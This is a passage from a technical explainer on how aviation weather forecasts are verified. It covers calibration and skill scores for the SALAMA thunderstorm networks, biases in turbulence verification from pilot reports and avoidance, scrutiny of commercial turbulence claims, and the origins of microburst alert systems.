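The formula also needs a good estimate of *g*. For a later version, the DLR team estimated it from lightning records for July and August of 2018 to 2022 and got 1.93%, with a 90% interval from 1.69% to 2.16%. The formula converts a raw output of 0.90 to 0.13 at the low end of that interval and 0.17 at the high end.

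### Reliability diagrams and the Brier skill score

Probabilities are calibrated if storms occur in 20% of the cases with a 20% forecast, 50% of the cases with a 50% forecast, and so on. The DLR researchers checked this with a reliability diagram, the usual method. They sorted the test cases into ten bins by forecast probability, then plotted the share of cases in each bin that had a storm against the bin's average forecast. Points for calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If 1,000 cases had an average forecast of 0.25 and 300 of them had storms, the point would be at (0.25, 0.30), above the diagonal, and the forecasts would be slightly too low.

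The curve for SALAMA's raw output was far below the diagonal at every probability because the model greatly overestimated the risk. After the correction, the curve was close to the diagonal near 0 and 1. Below about 0.6 it was above the diagonal, so storms were somewhat more frequent than forecast. The researchers considered this good enough and did not fit a further adjustment.

A useful forecast needs resolution as well as calibration. Its probabilities must move well away from the base rate and still match the observed frequencies. A forecast that gave every case the base rate of 2.1% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone make a decision.

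The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the storm happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Take the cases with a raw output of 0.90, in which storms actually occur about 16% of the time:

forecasting 0.16: 0.16 × 0.84² + 0.84 × 0.16² = 0.13

forecasting 0.90: 0.16 × 0.10² + 0.84 × 0.90² = 0.68

No other forecast for these cases would score better than 0.16 on average. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper because a forecaster cannot improve it by overstating or understating the risk.

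For rare events the Brier score is small whatever the forecaster does. Forecasting a probability of zero for every case gives 0.021, which looks excellent. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecast with a constant forecast of the base rate:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / [*g*(1 − *g*)]

A perfect forecast scores 1, and the constant forecast scores 0. Forecasting zero every time scores −0.02. SALAMA scored 0.209, so its squared error was about a fifth smaller than the constant forecast's.

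Murphy showed in 1973 that this skill score equals resolution minus a penalty for poor calibration, once both are on the same scale. The two parts need separate attention because a better-calibrated network can still have little skill. The DLR team compared SALAMA with a network whose only input was simulated radar reflectivity. *A machine-learning approach to thunderstorm forecasting through post-processing of simulation data* (Vahid Yousefnia, Bölle and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the SALAMA paper, reports that the reflectivity network was better calibrated than SALAMA. Its skill score was only 0.063, however, because its forecasts were rarely far from the base rate, with fewer than 1% above 0.2.

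### The 2023 results

Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues calculated POD and precision at the threshold where warnings were as frequent as storms. Misses and false alarms are then equal in number, so POD and precision are equal apart from rounding. This rule is convenient for comparing models, but it does not account for which error is worse.

| | SALAMA | Simulated radar reflectivity alone |
|---|---|---|
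| POD | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Precision | 0.402 | 0.188 |
| CSI | 0.252 | 0.104 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.358 | 0.141 |
| Brier skill score | 0.209 | 0.063 |

The 2023 preprint gives SALAMA's threshold as 0.193, but the journal version gives 0.148 with identical scores. This difference doesn't affect the scores as long as warnings were as frequent as storms, but anyone reusing the threshold should recalculate it.

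In 100,000 cases with 2,100 storms, these rates amount to about 850 hits, 1,250 misses and 1,250 false alarms. SALAMA missed about three in five storms, and about three in five of its warnings were false. As with Finley's forecasts, accuracy does not reflect this skill. SALAMA's accuracy was 97.5%, lower than the 97.9% for never warning, yet 2,100 random warnings would produce only about 44 hits, compared with SALAMA's 850. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.358, a large improvement on the 0.021 (the base rate) that a random ranking would score, even though it looks poor beside the turbulence classifier's AUC of 0.928.

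The scores in the table come from forecasts at most two hours old. Some are "zero-hour" forecasts, which reach users only after the hour they describe, so they are a poor guide to what a dispatcher could have known when planning a flight. The researchers therefore also tested SALAMA at fixed lead times, meaning the time between the start of the weather-model run and the forecast hour. Skill fell roughly exponentially after the first hour. But even at 11 hours, SALAMA did better than the reflectivity network did at any lead time.

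A threshold that suits one lead time may not suit another. With the threshold fixed, POD and precision diverged as the lead time grew, so the frequency of warnings no longer matched that of storms.

### SALAMA 1D

The first version of the network takes 21 inputs, mostly summaries of the air column, such as the total water in it. In *Inferring Thunderstorm Occurrence from Vertical Profiles of Convection-Permitting Simulations*, Vahid Yousefnia, Metzl and Bölle (2024) replaced these inputs with ten variables, including wind, temperature, humidity and cloud ice, at each of 65 heights. They trained this network, SALAMA 1D, on the summers of 2021 and 2022 and tested it on July and August 2023. They also retrained the original network and ran it on the same cases.

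| | Original SALAMA, retrained | SALAMA 1D |
|---|---|---|
| POD | 0.414 | 0.465 |
| CSI | 0.261 | 0.303 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.397 | 0.452 |
| Brier skill score | 0.234 | 0.281 |

The area under the precision-recall curve rises from 0.358 to 0.452 between the two papers' headline results, a gain of 0.094. When both networks are tested on the same cases, the gain is 0.055. The other 0.039 came from changes that also helped the original network, such as a different set of test days and weather data on the model's own grid.

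The researchers also trained a version of SALAMA 1D on the same number of examples, all from 2021, and it scored 0.439. Most of the gain over the original network therefore came from the vertical profiles, and a smaller part came from training on a greater variety of storms.

### Whole days as the unit of testing

A thunderstorm covers many grid points and can last for hours, so randomly assigning single cases to training or testing would risk the same leakage as in the turbulence study. In the first SALAMA study, the researchers instead randomly assigned whole days to training, validation (used to decide when to stop training) or testing. They started each day at 08:00 UTC, when lightning was least frequent, because a storm that forms in the afternoon can continue past midnight.

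This assumes that storms on one day are of little help in predicting storms on the next. A hot, unstable spell can last most of a week, so some leakage may have remained. The test of SALAMA 1D was stricter because its training data came from earlier years. The even-numbered days of July and August 2023 were used for testing and the odd-numbered days only for validation.

The first test may have understated how much the network's skill declines with lead time. In the 2023 study, the original network's skill fell by at most 30% between the shortest lead time and 11 hours. In the stricter 2024 test, it fell by about twice as much. Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues suggest that the more varied test days may be the reason.

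Days also matter for the error bars, which researchers usually calculate with the bootstrap. They draw cases at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the original size. They calculate the score, repeat the whole process many times and report the range containing the middle 90% of the results. This method treats every case as separate evidence. But if 3,000 cases come from the same afternoon, and the weather model put that afternoon's storms in the wrong place, most of those cases are wrong for the same reason.

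The first study resampled single cases and reported an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.358, plus or minus 0.018. The second resampled whole days, with all their cases, 10,000 times. Its test set also had 100,000 cases, but they came from only 30 days. The retrained original network had an area of 0.397, with an interval from 0.326 to 0.452, three and a half times as wide as the first. The two test sets differ, so resampling by day may not account for all of the extra width, but the first interval was almost certainly too narrow.

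SALAMA 1D was clearly better than the other network on these days, even though its wide interval, from 0.391 to 0.499, overlaps the other's considerably. Both networks do well on easy days and badly on hard ones, so their scores rise and fall together. Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues therefore calculated the difference between the networks within each resample. The difference was 0.055, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.076. The gain from adding a second summer of training data was much less certain, at 0.012 ± 0.011.

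Even resampling by day can't show how much the scores would vary from one summer to another, because all 30 days came from the same two months.

### Averaging 20 forecasts

The weather model behind SALAMA produces 20 forecasts, called ensemble members, from slightly different estimates of the current weather. Their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The first two studies calculated a storm probability from one member at a time. Vahid Yousefnia, Bölle and Metzl (2025), in *Increasing NWP Thunderstorm Predictability Using Ensemble Data and Machine Learning*, ran SALAMA 1D on all 20 and averaged the probabilities. By the Brier skill score, an averaged forecast for 11 hours ahead was as good as a single-member forecast for 5 hours ahead, which could give a dispatcher six more hours of notice.

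They also derived how large the gain should be. Suppose that each member's probability has variance σ² over the test cases, and that any two members have covariance γ. Averaging *N* members changes neither the mean forecast nor its covariance with the storms that occurred. It does reduce the variance, from σ² to σ²/*N* + γ(*N* − 1)/*N*. The Brier score falls by the same amount as the variance, so

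gain in Brier skill score = (*N* − 1)/*N* × (σ² − γ) / [*g*(1 − *g*)]

The formula closely matched the measured gain. With 20 members, the first factor is 0.95, so adding more would increase the gain little unless it also made the members less alike. At the start of the forecast, γ was about 85% of σ², meaning the members mostly agreed, which limited the gain.

Averaging across members removes the rare probabilities close to 1 that single members produce. For the shortest forecasts, this made high probabilities slightly less well calibrated, but the improvement in resolution outweighed the loss in calibration. A threshold tuned on single-member forecasts would probably need resetting for averaged ones.

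The latest account, the conference abstract *SALAMA 1D* (Vahid Yousefnia, Metzl and Bölle, 2026), reports that retraining the network on a reanalysis from a wider version of the weather model can extend it to all of Europe. The abstract gives no scores for the larger area, where any correction would need a new base rate.

### How the definition of a storm changes the score

All the SALAMA scores so far depend on the rule that lightning within 15 km and 30 minutes counts as a storm. The rule allows for small errors in position and timing, which even a good weather model makes. A different rule would change the score for the same forecast.

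Imagine a single lightning flash and a forecast that places it 12 km too far east, with the right timing. Under the 15 km rule, every point within 15 km of the real flash is a storm case, and the forecaster warns every point within 15 km of the predicted one. The two circles overlap by about half. With a 9 km rule, both circles shrink and the overlap falls to about a fifth:

| Distance that counts as a storm | POD | CSI |
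|---|---|---|
| 15 km | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 9 km | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The position error is 12 km in both rows, yet the first CSI is nearly three times the second.

In the 2023 study, Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues trained and tested SALAMA under labeling rules with different distances and time windows. For the same summer's lightning, the base rate ranged from 0.17% under the strictest rule to 4.6% under the loosest. The area under the precision-recall curve rose as the rule became looser. A small part of the rise was automatic, because the area for a random ranking is about equal to the base rate, but most of it came from the task becoming easier.

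The distance and time tolerances were partly interchangeable. The score stayed nearly constant as long as the distance plus 5.6 m/s times the time window stayed constant, so allowing an extra half hour had about the same effect as allowing an extra 10 km. The 5.6 m/s figure is close to the speed at which winds over Central Europe carry storms along. Skill also declined more slowly with lead time when the tolerances were looser.

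Looser rules suit some users better than others. A dispatcher deciding how much room to leave around a destination may only need to know that storms are likely nearby, but a crew looking for a gap between two storms needs to know their positions much more precisely.

A network can also be trained to tolerate near misses. *Lightning Prediction under Uncertainty* (2025) introduced DeepLight, a network trained on radar and satellite data to predict lightning in the US. Its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, penalizes a prediction less the closer it is in space and time to the real lightning. Compared with a standard weighted loss, this raised the equitable threat score, which is the CSI after removing the hits expected by chance, by 17.8% for forecasts one hour ahead, 12.4% for three hours and 8.1% for six. SALAMA 1D has an equitable threat score of 0.293, but comparing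 the two networks would require the same lightning rule, region and season.

### Similar images that miss the extremes

SALAMA's developers chose scores that ignore correct negatives. Many studies that predict whole weather maps instead use measures from image processing, such as the correlation between predicted and observed maps. Munim (2025), in *Breaking the Statistical Similarity Trap in Extreme Convection Detection*, argues that these measures give high scores to blurry maps and hide the failure to predict extremes.

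Munim's models convert coarse weather data for Bangladesh and the Bay of Bengal into detailed satellite images of cloud temperature. Very cold cloud tops indicate strong updraughts, so the study treats pixels at or below 220 K (−53°C) as dangerous convection. One simple statistical model's images had a correlation of 0.979 with the real ones and scored 0.968 on structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. However, the model detected no dangerous pixels, so its CSI for dangerous convection was 0.000.

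Poor calibration, rather than blurring, is the main explanation for that result. The same model's typical error was 94 K, which is very large for cloud temperatures. Correlation does not change if every pixel is too warm by the same number of degrees, so a map can have the right pattern and still never get down to 220 K. Correcting the offset might have recovered many of the events.

The study's four neural networks give better evidence for Munim's argument:

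| Network | Typical error (K) | CSI at 220 K |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight CNN | 8.56 | 0.135 |
| Original U-Net | 8.76 | 0.122 |
| ResNet U-Net | 11.15 | 0.154 |
| Attention U-Net | 15.03 | 0.198 |

The network with the largest average error was the best at finding dangerous convection, and the two with the smallest errors were the worst, so average error would have been a poor basis for choosing a model. The ranking is uncertain, however. In a separate experiment, Munim trained an Attention U-Net on the same five inputs with the same procedure, and its CSI was 0.043 instead of 0.198. If two such similar runs can differ that much, chance in training could account for the differences between the four networks.

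Munim's own model, DART, has one part that predicts the ordinary background and another that predicts only the extremes. It had a CSI of 0.273 on 111 test images. An Attention U-Net trained with extra weight on cold pixels had a CSI of 0.270, but it marked nearly seven times the true number of pixels as dangerous, while DART marked two and a half times the true number.

Both CSIs look better than they are, because dangerous pixels were common in this test. They made up almost 20% of the full test set of 150 images, and an average of about 26% in the 111 images where they covered at least 1% of the area. Always warning gives a CSI equal to the base rate, so marking every pixel in the 111 images as dangerous would have scored about 0.26, and DART scored barely higher. The original SALAMA had a slightly lower CSI than DART, 0.252, but always warning would have scored only 0.021 on its test.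 Munim also compares DART's result with CSIs of 0.19 to 0.22 for leading US weather models, but without their base rates the comparison does not show which is better.

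## Turbulence forecasts checked against pilot reports and aircraft sensors

No network detects turbulence outside cloud the way the network used to test SALAMA detects lightning. Forecasters learn that air was rough mainly when an aircraft flies through it, and crews try to avoid rough air. A turbulence forecast's score can therefore depend on which crews report and which of them had seen the forecast, as well as on the forecast's quality.

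### From a weather model to a turbulence map

The main US turbulence forecast is Graphical Turbulence Guidance (GTG), which NCAR developed with FAA funding. It starts from a numerical weather model with grid points 13 km apart in version 3 and 3 km apart in version 4. Aircraft respond to eddies between about 100 m and 3 km across, most of them too small for either grid. GTG therefore assumes that larger features in the model are linked to the small eddies (Deierling, Pearson and colleagues, 2022, *The Graphical Turbulence Guidance Nowcast (GTGN) Product*). According to NCAR's *Graphical Turbulence Product (GTG-3)*, the system calculates several turbulence diagnostics from the model's forecast, weights them by how well they fit recent observations, and combines them into one map. Current versions express the map as eddy dissipation rate (EDR).

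GTG forecasts up to 18 hours ahead, which suits a dispatcher planning a route. For crews already in the air, NCAR built a nowcast, GTGN. Every 15 minutes it takes the latest one- or two-hour GTG forecast and adjusts it towards recent observations. These are pilot reports converted to EDR, automatic reports from aircraft sensors, and radar data, which can reveal turbulence inside cloud from the spread of velocities within the beam. If the forecast shows smooth air over Tennessee but two aircraft have just reported moderate turbulence there, GTGN raises the EDR around those aircraft.

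The National Weather Service put the current version into operation on 30 July 2026. It adds lightning and surface weather reports, and has a 3 km grid with 51 levels from 100 to 50,000 feet (National Weather Service, *Public Information Statement 26-08*, 2026).

In *Prepare for takeoff into smoother skies*, an article for NCAR that September, Merket (2026) wrote that GTGN makes flights safer by letting crews reroute around moderate and severe turbulence. It had passed an "extensive evaluation" and an FAA safety review, and pilots who tried it in the cockpit liked it. The article gives no POD, false alarm count or other score.

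In the US weather agency NOAA's *Assessment of the Graphical Turbulence Guidance, Nowcast (GTGN)*, Wandishin, Paulik and colleagues (2016) compared the first version of GTGN with the two-hour GTG forecast it started from, over one summer and one winter. In winter, GTGN had fewer misses and fewer false alarms. In summer, it caught many events that GTG missed, but only with a lower decision threshold. A GTGN map that was 45 minutes old still did much better than the corresponding GTG forecast.

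Some of that advantage comes from turbulence that persists. Deierling and colleagues compare a 16:00 nowcast with reports from the next 15 minutes, which the nowcast had not used. But an aircraft that reports rough air at 15:58 may still be in it at 16:02, and its second report then counts as an easy hit. The warning would help a crew following behind, but not the crew that reached the rough air first.

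### Why pilot reports cannot give a false alarm ratio

To count false alarms, researchers need to know where the air was smooth, and pilots often do not report smooth air. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aircraft fly 100,000 one-minute stretches, of which 1,000 are rough. A forecast warns of 800 of the rough stretches and of 9,900 of the 99,000 smooth ones. Pilots report half of the rough stretches. The table shows what a researcher would find if they also reported one smooth stretch in 100, or one in ten:

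| Smooth stretches reported | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct negatives | POD | FAR | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 100 | 99 | 891 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 10 | 400 | 100 | 990 | 8,910 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| All stretches, rough and smooth | 800 | 200 | 9,900 | 89,100 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The forecast and the weather are the same in every row. If controllers began asking crews more often whether the ride was smooth, the FAR would rise from 0.20 to 0.71, and someone comparing two years of reports might conclude that the forecast had got much worse.

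Brown and Young set out this argument in 2000. Write PODy for the share of "yes" reports that fell inside a warning, and PODn for the share of "no" reports that fell outside one. PODy is the ordinary POD, and PODn is one minus the false positive rate. The formula that gave the turbulence classifier's FAR at different base rates then becomes

FAR = 1 / [1 + (PODy / (1 − PODn)) × (number of "yes" reports / number of "no" reports)]

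The first ratio describes the forecast, while the second describes the pilots' habits. The reports alone are not enough to determine how far the second ratio is from the actual ratio of rough to smooth air.

Brown and Young also tested the point on real data by adding automatic accelerometer readings of smooth air to the "no" reports of turbulence. The estimated FAR rose dramatically, while PODy and PODn changed very little. In a simulation, they randomly deleted reports. This had little effect on any score when they deleted both "yes" and "no" reports, but it changed the FAR, the CSI and several skill scores when they deleted only one kind.

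Developers of turbulence and icing forecasts therefore report PODy and PODn separately. They usually add the share of the airspace covered by warnings, because a forecast can raise its PODy simply by warning almost everywhere. In one evaluation, an earlier version of GTG had a PODy comparable with that of the human-issued advisories, and its warnings covered a smaller area.

Even PODn can be misleading if the chance of a smooth report depends on the forecast. Controllers ask for reports where someone has forecast turbulence, so crews may be more likely to report a smooth ride inside a warning than outside one. If, in the example, crews reported 5% of the smooth stretches inside warnings and 1% of those outside, the reports would show 495 false alarms and 891 correct negatives. The measured PODn would be 0.64 instead of the true 0.90.

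### What automatic reports repair

Automatic EDR reports remove much of this problem. Software on the aircraft calculates the turbulence from its motion or from measured winds and transmits it without the crew having to decide anything. Cotter, Williams and colleagues write in *A Random Forest Turbulence Prediction Algorithm* that the reports include both positive and negative cases, arrive regularly and have fairly accurate positions and times. Takacs found far more EDR observations than pilot reports for February 2005, close to 1.5 million against about 36,000. In 2025, 3,344 aircraft in the programme run by IATA, the airlines' trade association, sent about 64 million reports.

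Some sensors report more often in turbulence. To save on communication costs, Delta Air Lines' system sent a routine report every 15 minutes and extra reports when turbulence crossed certain limits, including every peak EDR of 0.2 or more. Counting only the reports received would make the air look much rougher than it was. But researchers knew the rule, so they could infer that any minute without a report between two routine reports had an EDR below 0.2, and fill it in. They can't do this when a pilot doesn't report, because the pilot may have had a smooth flight or just been busy.

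A simpler option is to discard the extra reports. *A Generalized Richardson Number Diagnostic for Turbulence in the Free Atmosphere* (2026) tests turbulence diagnostics against EDR reports from commercial aircraft and keeps only the reports sampled once a minute along the flight track.

A researcher still has to decide what EDR counts as an event. Under the older international guidance, moderate turbulence starts at 0.3 and severe at 0.5. When NCAR researchers matched about 110,000 EDR reports with pilot reports, the typical values were lower, at 0.22 for moderate and 0.34 for severe. The choice of threshold strongly affects the base rate. Among 1.73 million Delta reports made near rain and above 25,000 feet, 4,301 had an EDR of at least 0.2, but only 631 reached 0.3.

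### A random forest for turbulence near storms

Those Delta reports come from *Using random forests to diagnose aviation turbulence*, by John K. Williams of NCAR (2013), which used automatic reports to train and test a classifier for turbulence caused by thunderstorms. (He is not the Williams whose estimates of clear-air turbulence over the North Atlantic appeared earlier.) Storms can make air rough well outside the cloud, where radar cannot detect it, and GTG at the time did not explicitly cover this kind of turbulence.

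Williams used reports from about 95 United Airlines and 80 Delta aircraft between March and November 2010, keeping only the reports made within 80 km of rain. A minute of flight counted as an event if its peak eddy dissipation rate (EDR) was above 0.2, which corresponds to light-to-moderate turbulence. Events made up 0.25% of minutes above 25,000 feet and 1.33% between 10,000 and 25,000 feet.

The predictors came from a weather model, radar, satellites and a lightning network. Williams started with 778 candidates, many describing the aircraft's surroundings, such as the highest cloud top within 40 km. He dropped those that contributed little, then repeatedly added and removed predictors to find the combinations with the best AUC, and ended with 39. At cruising levels, one of the two most useful was the distance to the nearest storm top above 10,000 feet.

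The decision trees in a random forest vote on each case. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the cases and chooses from a random subset of the predictors at each branch, so the trees make somewhat different errors. Williams dropped non-events from the training data until they made up 90% of the cases, a ratio that worked well in trials with 200 trees. Unlike Gökdeniz and Ülkü, he rebalanced only the training data.

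Like SALAMA's raw output, the votes needed correcting before they could serve as probabilities. Williams corrected them without a formula, by working out how often turbulence had occurred in the test cases with each number of "yes" votes, then smoothing the resulting curve. For example, if turbulence occurred in 3% of the cases in which 80 of the 200 trees voted "yes", 80 votes would mean a probability of 3%. This method needs plenty of test data, but it also corrects errors unrelated to the sampling.

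Williams did not set a single decision threshold. A dispatcher, a private pilot and an air traffic controller face different costs, so he left them to choose a point on the ROC curve according to how they weigh false alarms against misses. (He labels the horizontal axis "false alert ratio (FAR)", but it is the false positive rate.) To compare methods, he gave the AUC and the highest CSI and Peirce skill score that each reached at any threshold:

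| Method | AUC, above 25,000 ft | Highest CSI | Highest Peirce score | AUC, 10,000–25,000 ft | Highest CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.924 | 0.075 | 0.699 | 0.911 | 0.137 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.915 | 0.064 | 0.688 | 0.895 | 0.114 |
| Logistic regression | 0.915 | 0.060 | 0.677 | 0.893 | 0.112 |
| GTG version 3, one-hour forecast | 0.816 | 0.034 | 0.483 | 0.736 | 0.069 |
| Distance to storm | 0.743 | 0.021 | 0.389 | 0.650 | 0.042 |

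Most of the improvement over GTG came from the data. Logistic regression, a much simpler method than the random forest, raised the AUC at the upper levels from 0.816 to 0.915, and the random forest added only another 0.009. GTG was also at a disadvantage because it had no radar or satellite observations of the storms.

The forest's AUC of 0.924 is almost identical to the 0.928 of Gökdeniz and Ülkü's turbulence classifier, but its CSI of 0.075 reflects many false alarms at a base rate of 0.25%. If the forest caught 30% of events at the threshold with the best CSI, only about one warning in 11 would be right. That is still useful, at more than 30 times the rate for random warnings, but few dispatchers would reroute a flight because of it. At the lower altitudes, the AUC is lower, and the CSI is higher only because turbulence is more common there.

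Williams guarded against leakage by training on odd-numbered days and testing on even-numbered ones, or the reverse. Since a storm system can last more than a day, he also trained on one year and tested on the other, using data from 2010 and 2011. He left out the radar turbulence data, which was missing for 2011. The AUC fell from 0.919 with alternate days to 0.915 with separate years, so any leakage between neighbouring days was small.

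*A Hybrid Machine Learning and Fuzzy Logic Approach to CIT Diagnostic Development*, by Williams, Craig and colleagues, describes a more misleading result from an earlier version of the project. The first random forests had exceptionally good ROC curves. The team found that this was largely because turbulence was far more common below 15,000 feet, so altitude alone separated many events from non-events. That would have been little help to a crew cruising at 35,000 feet, and the team dropped the lower levels from later tests.

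### What came after the random forest

Williams expected the classifier to enter operation in 2014 as part of GTGN, but neither Wandishin and colleagues in 2016 nor the National Weather Service in its 2026 statement listed it among the inputs. Deierling, Sharman and colleagues wrote in *Diagnosis of Turbulence Associated with Convection* (2017) that GTG had not yet focused specifically on storm turbulence. By 2022, NCAR planned to include it in GTG version 4, the basis of the current nowcast.

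*Aviation turbulence forecasting at upper levels with machine learning techniques* later used the same method, training random forests, along with boosted trees, on six-hour forecasts from a 3 km weather model. Automatic EDR reports again supplied the training and test data. The models predicted turbulence several hours ahead, whereas Williams had diagnosed current conditions.

The definition of a single case has also changed. Williams scored each minute of flight separately because he wanted the probability of turbulence in a given minute. Wandishin, Pettegrew and colleagues (*Turbulence forecast verification using in-situ Eddy Dissipation Rate observations*, 2013) proposed also looking at whole events along a flight path, each with a start and an end. A ten-minute encounter that the forecast missed would then count as one miss instead of ten, which is closer to how a crew would see it.

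### When crews avoid the air in a warning

Automatic sensors on aircraft measure turbulence only where aircraft fly. In *Verification of aviation turbulence detection, nowcast, and forecast products*, Williams, Pocernich and colleagues (2010) considered pilot reports "essentially useless" for checking probability forecasts, but also warned that aircraft with sensors mostly sample air that pilots think is safe. If crews avoid areas where turbulence is forecast, some correct forecasts will not be recorded as hits because no aircraft was there to measure the turbulence.

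Take the earlier example again, with a sensor on every aircraft. The table compares three situations, ignoring the air that crews fly through instead:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | POD | False positive rate | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the forecast | 800 | 200 | 9,900 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Crews avoid three-quarters of the air in warnings | 200 | 200 | 2,475 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
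| Crews avoid 90% of the rough air in warnings and 50% of the smooth | 80 | 200 | 4,950 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

In the second row, the POD falls from 0.80 to 0.50 although the forecast is unchanged. Avoidance removes most of the hits but none of the misses, because pilots had no reason to avoid air where no turbulence was forecast. The FAR stays the same because avoidance removes hits and false alarms in equal proportion. Selective reporting by pilots distorts the FAR but does not change the POD.

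The third row is probably more realistic. Crews also have radar, reports from aircraft ahead and their own view of the clouds, so they are more likely to turn away from a warned area when it is actually rough. The record then contains mostly false alarms and misses, and the forecast looks poor on both measures. An airline that judged it by these scores might drop a forecast that was preventing most of the encounters it predicted.

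Williams argued that avoidance has little effect on the AUC, since the AUC does not depend on the relative numbers of events and non-events. This holds if avoidance removes events evenly across scores, but not if crews avoid the highest-scoring air most. In the example, the Peirce skill score, which is also insensitive to the base rate, falls from 0.70 to 0.47 between the first and second rows. Crews in 2010 could not see the output of Williams's classifier, but they could see storms on radar, and distance from a storm was among the classifier's best predictors. His AUC may therefore be somewhat lower than it would have been if aircraft had flown at random. Williams acknowledged that his probabilities apply only to the air that crews chose to enter.

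The problem will probably grow for GTGN now that it is in operation, because the crews who supply its test data can also see its warnings.

### Commercial claims of "90% accuracy" and half the encounters

SkyPath sells turbulence data to airlines. In *Closing the Gap*, its chief product officer, Zunder (2026), writes that the company's machine-learning nowcast predicts turbulence up to 12 hours ahead "with over 90% accuracy". He does not define accuracy or give a base rate, a threshold or a table of outcomes.

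If accuracy has its usual meaning, the share of all forecasts that are correct, 90% is unimpressive. When turbulence occurs in 1% of cases, never warning would score 99%. A nowcast that caught 90% of events and warned in 10% of smooth cases would be 90% accurate, yet about 92% of its warnings would be false. If SkyPath instead means that turbulence follows 90% of its warnings, the result would be extraordinary. Which meaning SkyPath intends is unclear from the article.

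An earlier post by SkyPath (2024) reports that the company had prior information on 100 of the 129 turbulence events it examined that ended in injuries, or 78%. This is a POD, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The information included reports from other aircraft as well as predictions, so the figure does not measure the nowcast alone. The post also doesn't give the amount of air the company had marked as turbulent on flights without injuries, which matters because marking every route as turbulent would have produced a POD of 100%.

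In *When Every Gallon Counts* (Zunder, 2026), the company reports that aircraft equipped with its system had roughly 50% fewer encounters with moderate or stronger turbulence than "control tails on the same routes", based on internal data from 2024 to 2026. Counting encounters doesn't require judging the forecast by the air that its users avoided, because a good warning should reduce encounters. Comparing aircraft on the same routes also accounts for differences between routes.

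Other differences could explain some or all of the gap. An airline that pays for turbulence data may already train its crews to avoid rough air more carefully. The two groups may also fly at different times of day or in different seasons, or detect turbulence differently. The article does not explain how the company counted encounters on aircraft without its system. It also omits the number of flights and encounters, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

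The 50% reduction in encounters does not show how many unnecessary detours the equipped aircraft made. Crews could halve their encounters by making long detours around every doubtful area. Zunder argues that the system saves fuel overall, and he describes a flight that carried 632 kg of extra fuel for forecast turbulence that never came.

Airlines make similar claims with less detail. In Al Bawaba's *Emirates reduces unexpected severe turbulence with new initiatives*, Emirates credits a combination of measures, including AI tools and shared turbulence data, with a "significant reduction" in unexpected severe turbulence over a year. Severe encounters are rare enough that the number could fall noticeably from one year to the next by chance or because of calmer weather.

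### A trial that would settle the claims

A randomised trial could separate the effect of a warning system from differences between airlines. Every aircraft would carry the same sensor, and the system would produce warnings for every flight, but only a random half of the crews and dispatchers would see them. The others would use their usual forecasts and radar. Randomising whole days or routes would be better than randomising single flights, because crews share information by radio.

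Before the trial, the airline would set the EDR threshold that counts as an encounter. It would then compare encounters, extra fuel and delay between the two groups, counting every flight in its assigned group even if the crew ignored the warnings.

The flights with hidden warnings would also provide a fairer test of accuracy. Researchers could compare each stored warning with the sensor record and calculate the POD and the FAR at the natural base rate, because the warnings would not have led crews to change course. Crews would still steer around storms they could see, so the scores would apply to the air that aircraft normally enter, which is what matters to an airline.

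Such a trial need not be large. If 1% of flights normally encountered moderate turbulence, about 4,700 flights in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Randomising by day would require more flights, because those on the same day share weather, but a large airline could still finish within months.

SkyPath also advertises a reduction of "up to 50%" in turbulence-related injuries. If one flight in 100,000 had such an injury, detecting a 50% reduction would take about 4.7 million flights with SkyPath and as many without it.

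## Microburst alerts at United States airports

Microburst alerts at major US airports, unlike commercial turbulence warnings, must meet a fixed numerical standard. The FAA requires its main detector, the Terminal Doppler Weather Radar (TDWR), to find at least 90% of microbursts, and no more than 10% of its alerts may be false. Engineers wrote the detector's rules by hand, but as with a machine-learned classifier, someone had to decide what counted as a real microburst in its tests and how many extra misses to accept for fewer false alarms.

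### From wind sensors to radar

An aircraft descends to land with its engines at low power. The headwind at the near edge of a microburst raises its airspeed and lift, so the crew may reduce power further to stay on the glide path. The sinking air and tailwind follow seconds later, when the aircraft is close to the ground and its engines are producing little power.

In June 1975 an Eastern Air Lines flight crashed during a thunderstorm on approach to Kennedy airport in New York, killing 113 people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crash led directly to the Low Level Wind Shear Alert System (LLWAS), a network of wind sensors around an airport. *Evaluation of Enhancements to the Low Level Wind Shear Alert System (LLWAS)* (Barab, Page and colleagues, 1988) describes the usual version, which had six sensors and compared the wind at each outlying one with a two-minute average from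 the centre of the airfield. An alarm sounded in the tower if the two winds differed by more than 15 knots, counting direction as well as speed.

The designers of LLWAS meant it to detect gust fronts and sea breezes, according to NCAR. These sweep across a whole airport, whereas a microburst can fit between sensors. On 9 July 1982, Pan Am flight 759 took off from New Orleans into a microburst and crashed, killing 153 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, described the alarms in a letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-13 through -26* (1983). LLWAS had sounded several times, most recently about four minutes before take-off, but was silent when the controller cleared the flight. The tower broadcast a wind shear advisory two seconds after the crash.

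The FAA improved the sensor networks and also turned to radar. In a five-week test at Denver in 1987, Barab and colleagues tried a new LLWAS algorithm with 12 sensors. It checked for air flowing out of triangles formed by neighbouring sensors, instead of relying on the centre of the airfield. It detected hazardous wind shear better than the old algorithm and gave fewer false alarms.

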